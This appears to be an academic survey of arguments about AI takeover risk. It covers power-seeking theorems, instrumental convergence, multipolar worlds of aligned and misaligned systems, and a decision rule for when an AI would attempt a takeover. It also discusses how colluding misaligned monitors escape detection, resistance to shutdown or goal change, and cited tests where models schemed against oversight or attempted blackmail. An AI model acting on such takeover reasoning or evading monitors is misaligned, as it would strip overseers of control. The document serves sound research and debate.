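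Whether AI could eventually disempower humanity depends on how fast defences improve as well as how fast AI does. Suppose, for illustration, that AI capability starts at 1 and doubles every year, and that disempowering humanity requires a capability of 100. If that threshold stays fixed, AI crosses it in the seventh year. If better defences raise it by 50 percent a year, AI takes about 16 years to cross it. If they double it every year, AI never crosses it, even though its capability grows without limit. An argument that AI will cross the threshold because people will keep building more capable systems therefore also has to claim that defences will improve more slowly than AI.

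One of the defenders conceded that their response had not dealt with this well, and gave further reasons for concern. If AI progress were sudden, a system could outgrow society's institutions before they adapted. If it were gradual, people might own the whole economy on paper but find it increasingly hard to get the results they wanted. The defender also expected AI to improve much faster than people's ability to deal with it, so the outcome would depend heavily on whether AI systems can supervise other AI systems. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) describe the hope that developers can use each aligned and capable system to test the safety of a more capable one. Researchers are still trying to find out how capable the systems tested this way can be. The critic was sceptical of very sudden progress but worried that society might adapt too slowly even with years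 of warning.

Whether defence can keep up also depends on how much people spend on it, because small budgets favour the attacker while very large ones may favour the defender. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, gives an example from computer security, where an attacker needs to find only one weakness that the defender has missed. If a network has 100 weaknesses and each side finds one at random, the defender has a 1 percent chance of having repaired the one the attacker found. A defender who can afford to find and repair 99 of them has a 99 percent chance.

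A defence has to hold every year, because a takeover would be permanent. A 1 percent chance of failure each year adds up to 63 percent over a century. But if the chance starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the total never reaches 2 percent. So even if AI development never stops and some danger always remains, a takeover need not happen eventually.

### Rivals among the AI systems

The AI systems that keep a dangerous one in check might be dangerous themselves. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* (2025), describes a multipolar world with many superhuman systems, some or all of them misaligned. If one tried to take control, the others might stop it. Dung thinks that, in the ideal case, people might be as safe as if AI had never become so powerful. Perhaps for similar reasons, no human has yet caused an existential catastrophe. Nobody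 can do it alone, and large groups who want to do it would find it hard to coordinate.

If Dung is right, an AI could be far superior to people and still be unable to achieve its goals, because its strongest opponents would be other AI systems. But people could lose control anyway, as the chimpanzees in Carlsmith's example did even though no single human rules the Earth.

Thompson suggests that rivalry between AIs might protect people directly. If people can move from one AI's territory to another's, each AI has an incentive to take less of what they produce, because taking too much would drive them away and lose their future output. This works even if none of the AI systems is aligned, as long as they want what people produce. Mohseni shows that competition between AI systems can't raise the human share above 1 − θ, which falls to zero as the systems stop needing human help.

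The first system will have rivals only if later systems survive it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this as a race that depends on the lag before a second system starts to develop, the time the first needs to plan and carry out an attack, and the time the second needs to prepare a defence. The first system ends up alone if its attack takes less time than the lag and the defence combined. If the lag is 60 days, the attack takes 6 and the defence takes 3, the first system wins easily, since 6 is much less than 63. If the lag is 15 days and the attack takes 30, with the same defence time, the second system is ready after 18 days and survives. Even with some random variation in all three times, the chance of a single winner in the second case is only about 0.3 percent. Greater intelligence matters in this model only if it changes one of the three times, so a modestly more intelligent system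 with a two-month head start might defeat every rival when a much more intelligent one with a week's head start might not.

### Aligned and misaligned systems dividing the world

Cappelen and colleagues answered Dung with a simple model of what people could expect if many systems survived. Each superintelligence has the same fixed chance of being aligned. If there is only one, humanity survives only if it is aligned. If there are many, some are aligned and others are not. The model assumes that the systems bargain instead of fighting, and that the aligned ones receive resources in proportion to their numbers.

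In a related thought experiment, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of being aligned. If there is only one, people have a 10 percent chance of getting all resources and otherwise get none. If there are a thousand, about a hundred will be aligned, and people can rely on getting roughly a tenth of all resources.

The average share is 10 percent in both worlds, but the second guarantees it. That guarantee matters a lot to anyone who cares more about the first tenth of the world's resources than about the last. Suppose the value of a share is its square root, so that having everything is worth 1. The certain tenth is then worth 0.32, while a 10 percent chance of everything is worth only 0.10, the same as a guaranteed 1 percent.

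This certainty comes from assuming that the systems are independent. With ten systems, the chance that at least one is aligned is then 65 percent, and with fifty it is more than 99 percent. But copies of one model, or systems affected by the same flaw in training, may be aligned or misaligned together, and if they always are, having a thousand of them is no safer than having one.

The result changes further if bargaining may break down into a war that no human survives. Humanity's chance of survival is then the chance of peace, which is better than 10 percent unless war is very likely. But its average share is now smaller than with a single superintelligence, and is 5 percent if war and peace are equally likely. By the square-root measure, the world with many systems is better only if the chance of peace is above about 32 percent.

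Bargaining might well break down. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that two standard causes of war are especially likely between people and AI. One is poor information, because AI systems' capabilities are hard to measure and their reasoning is hard to interpret. The other is that credible promises are hard to make. An AI that is growing stronger can't easily assure anyone that it will keep an agreement once it has more power, so the other side may prefer to act while it still can. Aligned and misaligned AI systems might understand one another better than people understand either, but a side that expected to fall behind would have the same reason to strike early.

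Cappelen and colleagues add that misaligned systems might find it relatively easy to destroy humanity even when aligned ones are present. In that case, having many systems makes humanity less safe. If each of 900 misaligned systems had a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying humanity by itself, the chance that at least one would do so would be 59 percent. The hundred aligned systems help only if they can block such an attack, and a larger share of the world's resources doesn't ensure that they can.

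Collusion could also weaken the aligned systems. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hope that people could have influence as members of a coalition, as small countries do, even when most AI systems are misaligned. But the misaligned systems could form a coalition too, and copies of one model might find this easy. Suppose they act as a single bloc, and each side's share equals its chance of winning a fight. If that chance is proportional to the side's numbers, the aligned side still gets 10 percent. If it is proportional to the square of those numbers, the aligned side gets 10² / (10² + 90²), or about 1.2 percent.

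The last complication is an *alignment tax*, meaning that whatever makes systems aligned also makes them less capable than misaligned ones. If each aligned system is half as strong, the 100 aligned systems count as 50 against 900 misaligned ones, and their share falls from 10 percent to 5.3 percent. If the larger bloc's advantage is also squared, their share falls to about 0.3 percent.

These shares could also change over time. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) raises the possibility that AI systems will copy themselves up to the limits of the available energy and then undergo strong evolutionary selection. An aligned system that gives resources to people has less left for making copies. Mohseni calculates that, if systems multiply in proportion to the resources they keep, misaligned systems spread when the share that aligned systems give to people is larger than the expected penalty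 for misalignment, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the fraction of resources confiscated.

Suppose aligned systems give people 20 percent of their resources, and monitors who are all aligned would catch 80 percent of misaligned systems and confiscate half of their resources. The expected penalty is 40 percent, which is more than aligned systems give up, so a few misaligned systems would die out. But if the monitors come from the AI population itself, and misaligned monitors report nothing, the penalty falls as misaligned systems become more common. Once misaligned systems make up more than half of the population, they take over. If 90 percent of the population starts out misaligned, there would be too few aligned monitors even if each caught every offender it monitored and confiscated everything, unless aligned systems gave people less than a tenth of their resources. Mohseni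 therefore recommends that monitors come from outside the population they monitor.

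## Whether misaligned agents would try to take control

An agent that would win a struggle with humanity may have no reason to start one. In one of Grace's scenarios, superintelligent AI systems try to maximise Amazon's market share, broadly within the law. They do well, and people buy huge amounts from Amazon and often wonder whether it is too much, but killing everyone never looks like the best strategy. The achievement step holds in this scenario because the powerful agents achieve their misaligned goals, but humanity stays in charge.

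The risk argument therefore also needs a claim about what agents would attempt. Its defenders usually rely on the thesis of instrumental convergence. Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of this thesis tend to run together:

- *Goal Realization*: some things, such as power, would increase an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
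- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, and Thorstad hopes to receive a salary every month, so the first two claims are true of Thorstad and money. But Thorstad would not rob a bank, even if it were possible to get away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people seek power over the whole world. Thorstad thinks the rest don't try partly because they expect to fail and partly because most of them find the prospect unappealing.

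The first claim doesn't establish the second. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that a billion dollars would help with most of Gallow's goals, but trying to become a billionaire would take time Gallow values more than the money, and would probably fail.

A misaligned AI might lack the scruples that stop Thorstad from robbing a bank. Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't overthrow anyone to promote it. To do that, an AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else so much that ordinary gains in it outweighed the harm of disempowering people. Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. It refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up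 the research, and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about what an agent would do when it had something to gain, and Cappelen and colleagues cite tests in which leading models schemed against oversight or attempted blackmail.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to give instrumental convergence a mathematical basis. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each of which pays a reward. A *reward function* lists what every state pays, and it stands for the agent's goal. An *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. A very small decision tree is enough to show how the proof works:

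```
Start --- shut down ---> Off
  |
  +------ stay on -----> On ---> A
                          |
                          +----> B
```

Once the agent reaches a final state (Off, A or B), it stays there forever. Suppose it cares about its long-run average reward, so that only the final state matters, and that the three states give rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in one of the six possible orders.

| Off pays | A pays | B pays | Best first move |
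|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on wins by four to two, and the proof explains why it could never lose such a vote:

1. Take any order that favours shutting down, such as 3 for Off, 1 for A and 2 for B.
2. Swap the rewards of Off and A. Staying on is now best, because the agent can go to A and collect the 3.
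3. Every order that favours shutting down has its own partner of this kind, so at least as many orders favour staying on.
4. B has no counterpart on the shutdown branch, so staying on also wins the two orders in which B pays most.

The general theorem applies whenever one branch contains a copy of the other, meaning that all of the other branch's possibilities would appear in it if the states were relabelled. For any reward function, at least as many of the ways of reassigning its rewards to states favour the branch with more options as favour the other one. Turner and colleagues use "most" reward functions in this sense. In Pac-Man, a player about to meet a ghost can die at once or go elsewhere and keep thousands of later states within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

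Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state, roughly as the average reward that an agent could go on to collect from there across many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

- s is the state, and R(s) is the reward that it pays. The formula subtracts this because the agent can't influence where it already is.
- γ is the *discount rate*, a number between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its value, so an agent with γ close to 1 is far-sighted.
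- V*(s, γ) is the largest total reward that the agent can expect to collect from s onwards.
- E is the average over the possible reward functions.
- The fraction (1 − γ) / γ converts the total into an average per step.

If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, Off has power 1/2, the average of one random number. On has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

But more power is not always better. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one move leads towards three final states and another leads more directly towards only two of them. The first move has more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because the second move is quicker for an agent that wants either of the two states both moves can reach. The formula for power also counts actions that a real agent would never discover, so it gives anyone in a lottery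 shop the power to win, because some choice of ticket would win.

The theorem concerns optimal policies in finite environments. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal, that agents can observe only part of the environment in most real tasks, and that designers usually try to choose a good reward function. They say they have not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power, and they do not yet understand when an agent that seeks power would also take it away from others.

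### Objections to the theorem

Thorstad's first objection is that avoiding shutdown falls far short of taking over the world. An AI might avoid shutdown by hiding a copy of itself, without ruling anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents would gather resources at other agents' expense, but the theorem doesn't show this. Gallow has argued that disempowering people could even reduce an AI's options by leaving it with fewer agents to interact with. An agent also has power in the theorem's sense if it is well placed to achieve its goals, even if its goal is to save whales.

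Defenders could reply that as long as people control the off switch, an AI can be safe from shutdown only by controlling those people. Thorstad accepts that the argument would work if AI systems saw disempowering humanity as necessary to prevent shutdown. Whether they would depends on how easily they could protect themselves in other ways, which the theorem doesn't cover.

For the second objection, suppose developers replace the Off state with Dreamland, a set of 98 connected states in which the AI harmlessly counts sheep and which it can never leave. If all 100 final states give different rewards, the best one is in Dreamland in 98 percent of the possible rankings. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents would choose to enter Dreamland, and the danger would be easy to avoid. But an AI seems more likely to regard the 98 ways of counting sheep as much the same. In that case, the number of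 states on a branch is weak evidence of whether an agent would choose it, which also undermines the original argument about shutdown.

The theorem's result depends on which states count as different, and the mathematics can't settle that. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats the theorem as a forecast. An AI can certainly affect the world in more ways when it is running than when it is off, but this matters only if the AI cares about the differences between them.

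Thorstad's third objection is that training doesn't pick reward functions at random. Consider someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values she assigns to those two acts is mathematically possible, but that doesn't mean the swap could easily have happened. In the table above, suppose training makes each of the two orders that favour shutting down 40 times as likely as each of the other four. The AI then accepts shutdown with probability 80/84, or about 95 percent, even though four of the six orders favour staying on.

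*What power-seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier working paper by Thorstad (2024), also discusses a theorem about resources by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. Their agent divides the universe into regions, adds up the value it finds in each, and moves resources between them. It will drain any region it is indifferent to if it can use the resources elsewhere. Thorstad regards this as a claim about how the agent makes trade-offs. An AI indifferent to Earth would strip it of resources, but the theorem doesn't show whether AI systems would be indifferent to Earth.

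The same paper objects that such models assume AI systems intelligent enough to defeat humanity but unable to understand the reasons against doing so. But as Häggström replied to Müller and Cannon, an agent can understand a reason without being motivated by it. Thorstad grants that superintelligent systems might lack moral motivation, but says that this claim needs an argument. The objections show that the theorems don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but not that it is false.

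### Predicting an agent whose goals are unknown

Gallow imagines a superintelligence named Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, an assumption that favours the risk argument. When Sia chooses among n acts, Gallow calls an act convergent if the chance that she chooses it is greater than 1/n. This standard is easy to meet, since with four acts available, one with a 26 percent chance of being chosen would be convergent.

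Even so, Gallow finds only three general biases. Sia tends to leave less to chance, to preserve her present desires, and to choose acts that give her more choices later. Gallow finds none towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or gathering resources. If Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, a detour to acquire resources would delay the milk. Whenever two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each.

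A critic objected that none of the models contained an action like those on Bostrom's list of convergent means. Gallow replied that the aim was to prove things about every decision Sia could face. That generality also limits the result, because a bias that doesn't exist across all decisions may still exist in the ones real AI systems face. Gallow accepts that having more choices later can coincide with survival or with acquiring power in a particular case. Being switched off usually leaves an agent with no later choices.

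*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes one of the three biases, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence. He treats an agent's position as a set of lotteries, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus some extra ones, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If it improves on the other position in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to reach it. Survival usually has this advantage over destruction, because a surviving agent can nearly always do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it.

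Most real choices involve giving up some options, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices in a way that predicts what an agent with unknown goals would do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any single outcome to 1/4, leaving the other nine at 1/12 each.

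- An agent that is easy to please likes nine outcomes and hates one. The first position is worth 1 to it, and the second is worth 11/12.
- An agent that is hard to please likes only one outcome. The first position is worth 1/9 to it, and the second is worth 1/4.

Nobody can say which position offers more power without knowing which sort of agent is choosing.

This uncertainty matters less when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome it likes. Tarsney thinks most agents that maximise expected utility would be tempted to seek such power, unless they could expect a very good outcome without it or seeking it had very large downsides. In a multipolar world, where no agent could hope for that much power, he thinks instrumental convergence may be relatively uninformative.

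Tarsney also leaves open when seeking power means taking it from others. In his example, friends ordering a pizza are all so meek that they would accept any suggestion, so each has complete power over the toppings. Agents have reason to fight over power when they want different things and won't defer to one another.

### When a takeover attempt is worth the risk

Tarsney's two exceptions and Gallow's remarks about costs fit into one rule. An agent that maximises expected utility should attempt a takeover if

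pW + (1 − p)F > C

- p is the chance that the attempt succeeds.
- W is the value to the agent of winning, after subtracting whatever the attempt costs.
- F is the value to the agent of trying and failing.
- C is the value to the agent of cooperating, which means carrying on without an attempt.

If winning is better than failing, this is equivalent to p > (C − F) / (W − F). When W is 1 and F is 0, the condition becomes p > C.

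| Agent | W | F | C | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets most of what it wants by cooperating | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | Above 90% |
| Gets almost nothing by cooperating | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | Above 1% |
| Gets half, and loses everything if it fails | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Above 50% |
| Gets half, and loses little if it fails | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Above 17% |
| Dislikes what a takeover involves | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | No chance is high enough |

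The last row shows Thorstad's bank robbery example. A successful robbery is worth less to the person than staying at home, so the attempt would not be worthwhile even if success were certain. An AI might be similarly averse to seizing power. Tarsney observes that if we knew nothing about an agent, we should think it equally likely to be attracted to power or averse to it. Developers know more than that because they choose the training, and they can try to produce the aversion.

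Whether an agent would try to take control also depends on how much it values resources beyond a small share. Suppose cooperation gives an AI a millionth of the world's resources, and a failed takeover attempt gives it nothing. If twice the resources are always worth twice as much to it, C is one millionth, and any chance of winning everything above one in a million justifies an attempt. If it values a share at the square root of its size, C is 0.001, and the chance must be above one in a thousand. If its goal is to deliver today's parcels, a millionth of the world's resources may be all it needs, which would make C close to 1.

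Grace objects that taking over the universe would be extremely difficult and take enormous resources. She would like some good romance, and controlling the universe would help if it were effortless, but she considers it a laughable plan for finding romance. In the rule, her p is close to zero, and the effort would reduce both W and F. She agrees that a takeover would be easier for an AI, but asks whether it would be so much easier that a laughable plan becomes the obvious one. She treats this as a question about quantities, which is consistent with the rule.

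Short-term goals also make an attempt to take control less attractive. A player who cares most about the current timed chess game shouldn't stop to gather resources for playing better, because the game would end before they arrived. Grace doubts that many buyers want AI systems with goals a hundred years away.

The rule also assumes a consistent maximiser, and Grace notes that no physical system is one, because the calculations are intractable. An AI could behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, with plans and forecasts, and never consider manipulating everybody's brains, because its designers didn't build it to behave that way. Such an AI would ignore a chance of takeover that a maximiser would take. How close future agents will be to maximisers is an empirical question.

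Because the rule includes p, more agents would try to take control if the achievement step is strong. Suppose W is 1, F is 0, and the values of C in a population of AI agents are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If each agent has a 10 percent chance of success, a tenth of them have reason to try, and 1 percent of the population would be expected to try and win. If the chance is 90 percent, nine-tenths have reason to try, and 81 percent would be expected to try and win. Grace's objection is therefore strong when agents have little power, but it weakens as they gain more.

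An agent has to act on its own estimate of p, which may be wrong. If C is 0.5 and the agent estimates p at 0.6, it will try. If p is actually 0.05, such attempts will fail 19 times out of 20. Failed attempts by overconfident agents could warn people before any agent was able to succeed, provided the failures were not catastrophic.

### What AI systems have to lose

Grace's examples are agents that do well by ordinary means, so their C is high. Cappelen and colleagues, citing work by Goldstein, consider AI systems in hostile conditions, where people keep destroying them and replacing them with better models, take the products of their labour, and frustrate most of their goals. Such a system has little to lose, so if C is 0.02, F is 0.01 and W is 1, a chance of success just above 1 percent is enough to make an attempt worthwhile.

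The two positions are compatible, because both follow from the same rule with different inputs. The disagreement is about what a misaligned AI could expect from cooperating. By definition, it has goals that people don't want it to have. If they discovered those goals, they would probably retrain or delete it, so its prospects may be poor even if nobody means to treat it badly. Better monitoring makes a takeover harder, which lowers p, but it also lowers C for a misaligned system that expects to be caught. An AI that could pursue its goals openly, as in the Amazon scenario, would have less reason to attempt a takeover.

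Cappelen and colleagues break the danger into three probabilities: that an AI seeks power and self-preservation at some point, that people treat it very badly, and that a catastrophe follows if both are true. They give no figures, but illustrative values of 50, 30 and 20 percent multiply to 3 percent. That would be enough for their argument, because they need this danger to lower the chance of successful alignment by only a few percentage points.

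If poor prospects make AI systems dangerous, people could reduce the danger by improving those prospects. Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, argue that by default the *dominant strategy* for both humans and AI systems, meaning the best one whatever the other side does, will be to disempower or destroy the other side permanently. They propose giving AI systems some of the private-law rights that corporations already have, such as the rights to make contracts and hold property, so that both sides can gain from trade.

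A simple game shows how this could work. Suppose each side gets 2 if both hold back and 1 if both attack, while a side that attacks alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Attacking is better whatever the other side does. Now suppose trade raises the value of peace from 2 to 4. Holding back is then better if the other side holds back, since 4 is more than 3, but attacking is still better if the other side attacks. Each side will therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Goldstein expects war because the sides would have poor information and could not guarantee their promises, and both problems would also make it hard for either side to trust the other.

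Rights could also make a takeover easier. Suppose property rights raise an AI's C from 0.01 to 0.3, but also let it buy enough computers and human help to raise its p from 0.005 to 0.35. If W is 1 and F is 0, the AI has no reason to attempt a takeover before it receives the rights, but has one afterward. Salib and Goldstein themselves say the rights are "not a panacea" and that catastrophic conflict could still arise in many ways. The proposal works best for AI systems whose goals trade can largely satisfy, because an AI that always wants more would still weigh its income against control of the whole world.

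### Whether conflict leads to destruction

An AI could seek power, and come into conflict with people over it, without destroying humanity. Svarc makes this point in *Defending Alignment*, replying to Cappelen and colleagues' argument that AI workers trained to promote some people's welfare over others' would end up in significant conflict with humans. Svarc argues that nation-states also plan for the long term, favour their own citizens and come into conflict with other people, but that this alone is little reason to think they will destroy humanity. Anyone who claims they will would have to describe a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons and the psychology of the leaders who control them.

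Svarc adds that instrumental convergence doesn't supply the mechanism, because it leaves open how much power an agent will seek. A father needs some resources to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always try to get more. The argument needs a stronger claim, which Svarc calls *Instrumental Power Risk*: for a wide range of plausible goals, pursuing power is an AI's best chance of getting what it wants overall, even if this destroys humanity. This claim resembles Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and Svarc finds no defence of it in Cappelen and colleagues' paper.

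Cappelen and colleagues accept the general point and say they meant only to lower the probability that alignment succeeds. But they see two differences between AI systems and states. States keep the peace partly through deterrence, because each fears the damage the other could do. Deterrence requires roughly comparable power, so people might be unable to deter an AI vastly more powerful than they are. In the decision rule, deterrence lowers F by making failure worse, so it has little effect on an agent that is almost certain to succeed. With W at 1 and C at 0.5, threatening to reduce F from 0 to −1 raises the required chance of success from 50 to 75 percent. That would stop an agent with a 60 percent chance, but not one with a 99 percent chance.

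The other difference is that Cappelen and colleagues are concerned with the next few thousand years, and they think states also carry a serious risk of causing an extinction-level catastrophe over that period. A constant risk of one in a thousand each year would add up to 95 percent over 3,000 years.

The reply about deterrence shows that one source of peace between states might be missing with an AI. It doesn't show that an AI would want to attack, and deterrence isn't the only thing that restrains states. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, and its neighbours have not conquered it, partly because of its allies and trade, but also because they have better uses for their resources. Even an AI that was sure to win would have reason to attack only if W were greater than C.

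In this exchange, "destroy" covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices and control their own destiny. An explanation of the last outcome only has to show why an AI would stop people from overruling it. An AI that expected people to change its goals would have a reason to do that, even if it had nothing to gain from their deaths.

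## What history and nature show about intelligence and control

No superhuman AI has competed with humanity, so both sides of the debate argue from older contests. Some are between species or individuals of unequal intelligence, and others involve small groups that seized power or organisations that outgrew their founders.

### Other species

Humans decide where most large wild animals may live, and people often attribute this to human intelligence. Grace points out that the same pattern doesn't hold among other animals. They vary widely in intelligence, but elephants don't rule gnats, and they don't obviously have more control over their environment than gnats do.

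This shows that intelligence doesn't automatically bring dominance, but elephants and gnats want few of the same things, so they barely compete. Animals that people have tried to get rid of are a better test. Humans wiped out many large, slow-breeding species, some of them unintentionally, but have fought rats and mosquitoes for centuries without eliminating them. Great intelligence was not enough against animals that breed fast and live almost everywhere. This comparison suggests that people would be at a disadvantage against AI, because they breed slowly, while software can be both intelligent and quick to multiply.

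Like Grace, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that human dominance comes from shared and accumulated knowledge, which he calls culture, rather than from individual brainpower. One of his examples is John Franklin's Arctic expedition, whose ships became trapped in ice in 1846. All 129 men died in a region where Inuit families had lived for centuries. The sailors were presumably as intelligent as the Inuit, but nobody had taught them how to live there.

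If Henrich is right, humans succeeded through culture rather than raw intelligence, although AI systems can draw on much of the same culture. His account also weakens one argument for a sudden leap in AI abilities. Human brains differ only slightly from those of other apes, yet humans can do far more, so some people expect a small step beyond human intelligence to have enormous effects too. Grace replies that some of the small differences may help humans communicate. An AI that learned from human writing already has that benefit, and a further small improvement need not bring another one like it.

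### Clever people

Grace also argues that intelligence doesn't seem to explain the big differences in power between people. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. According to Grace, people with an IQ of 130, which about 2 percent of the population reach, earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people with an average IQ of 100.

Those figures match an Ohio State University press release, *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007), about a survey of 7,403 Americans. Each extra IQ point was associated with $202 to $616 more income a year, and multiplying by 30 points gives Grace's range. The published abstract of the study, *Do You Have to be Smart to be Rich?* (Zagorsky, 2007), puts the lower bound slightly higher, at $234 a point, which makes the range about $7,000 to $18,500. The study found no strong link between intelligence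 and total wealth.

A Macmillan textbook gives the correlation between intelligence and income in these data as 0.30, so intelligence accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in income. If we convert incomes to ranks and assume that both measures follow a bell curve, a person with an IQ of 130 would earn more than a person with an IQ of 100 about two times in three, which is a real advantage but far short of control.

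Intelligence may matter even less among top earners. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, used test results from 59,000 Swedish men who had faced conscription. Ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above average, or an IQ of about 115. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them in pay. But *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation* reports that the relationship gets steeper near the top, so the plateau is not settled.

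Studies of chief executives show something similar. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, combined three traits that the Swedish army had measured at age 18: cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 5 percent on the combined measure. In an earlier version, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2014) noted that these executives were in the top 0.2 percent for pay. Of a million men, 50,000 would be in the top 5 percent for the traits, but only 2,000 would be in the top 0.2 percent for pay. The traits seem to be necessary for reaching the top, but most people who have them don't get there.

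The same is roughly true of politicians. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó and colleagues, 2017) found that Swedish local politicians and members of parliament were significantly smarter on average than the people they represented, and also smarter than their own siblings. Grace describes the distribution of intelligence among elected representatives as slightly shifted from everyone else's.

One objection is that people are too similar in ability for such data to show what a much larger difference would do. Grace answers with chess, where about 2,000 rating points separate the best and worst players, while guesses for the difference between amateur and random play run from 400 to 2,800. By that measure the human range is wide. But an AI could be outside that range, and extrapolating the income data soon gives absurd results. If each IQ point adds $616 a year, a system with an IQ of 1,000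 would earn about $554,000 a year more than the average person, which is less than many executives make. IQ also only ranks people against one another, so a score of 1,000 has no clear meaning.

Income is also a poor measure of what intelligence can achieve, because many clever people are not trying to get rich. Zagorsky observed that university car parks contain few Rolls-Royces, which could mean that professors are bad at making money or that they prefer academic work to better-paid jobs. The income data are therefore weak evidence about what a very intelligent agent could achieve if it devoted all its effort to gaining power. They are better evidence against the idea that AI systems slightly cleverer than people would accumulate power just by taking part in the economy.

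That idea is central to the slow branch of the risk argument, and Grace separates two claims in it. The first is that whoever has more control now will have an even larger share of control later. The second is that the more intelligent party will gain a larger share even if the other party starts with more of everything else. The evidence about individuals bears mostly on the second claim and doesn't support a strong version of it. If the first claim is true, it favours humanity as long as people start out with most of the resources.

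### The Spanish and Portuguese conquests

In the early sixteenth century, a few small European forces took control of large populations. Hernán Cortés invaded Aztec Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and ruled it two years later. Francisco Pizarro began the conquest of the Inca Empire with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, captured ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513.

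In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses these cases to argue against a simple model of AI takeover, in which an AI starts in a laboratory with almost no resources and so would need godlike technology to become stronger than the rest of the world combined. The conquistadors had no such technology. Their guns took two minutes to reload, they fought mostly with swords, and many of them gave up metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. They were nearly wiped out several times.

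Kokotajlo thinks they won because conquest is largely a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey. A conqueror offers a better *Schelling point* than rival rulers do, meaning a choice people make because each expects the others to make it. The conqueror doesn't have to defeat everyone at once, because each victory brings allies for the next battle. If every victory doubled the size of an army, 500 men would become 256,000 after nine victories. But even with a 90 percent chance of winning each battle, the army would have only a 39 percent chance of winning all nine.

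One objection is that the Spanish partly took over a war that their local allies wanted to fight, which makes the small number of Spaniards less astonishing. In the discussion after the talk, Kokotajlo put the share of native allies in Cortés's army at 98 percent. A participant who had read historians' work on the conquest added that many indigenous peoples were hostile to one another and looked for partners against the strongest local power. The Spanish then governed through existing elites and systems of tribute, and took a very long time to establish more direct control; the last native rebellion in Mexico ended in 1933.

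Other critics attribute the conquests mainly to smallpox, measles and other diseases that Europeans brought with them. Kokotajlo answers that disease played no part in Afonso's success and had too small an effect in the Americas to explain the other conquests. Suppose a region has 10,000 times the strength of its invaders, and disease kills 90 percent of its people. If strength falls in proportion, the invaders still face odds of 1,000 to one. The critics reply that a society that has lost nine-tenths of its people can no longer coordinate. If its strength fell by 99.9 percent, the odds would be only ten to one. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, a list of expectations written before reading the histories in detail, Kokotajlo allows that disease may have reduced the number of Inca troops and set off a civil war. After reading several histories, Kokotajlo still thought the original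 argument held.

The size of the technological gap is also disputed. Some military historians consider Native American weapons thousands of years behind those of Europe and Asia, and small groups of Spanish cavalry routed thousands of soldiers who had never faced horses. Kokotajlo gives more weight to experience. The Spanish had dealt with unfamiliar societies before, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés. The Inca had no comparable experience, and their emperor came to meet Pizarro, who kidnapped him.

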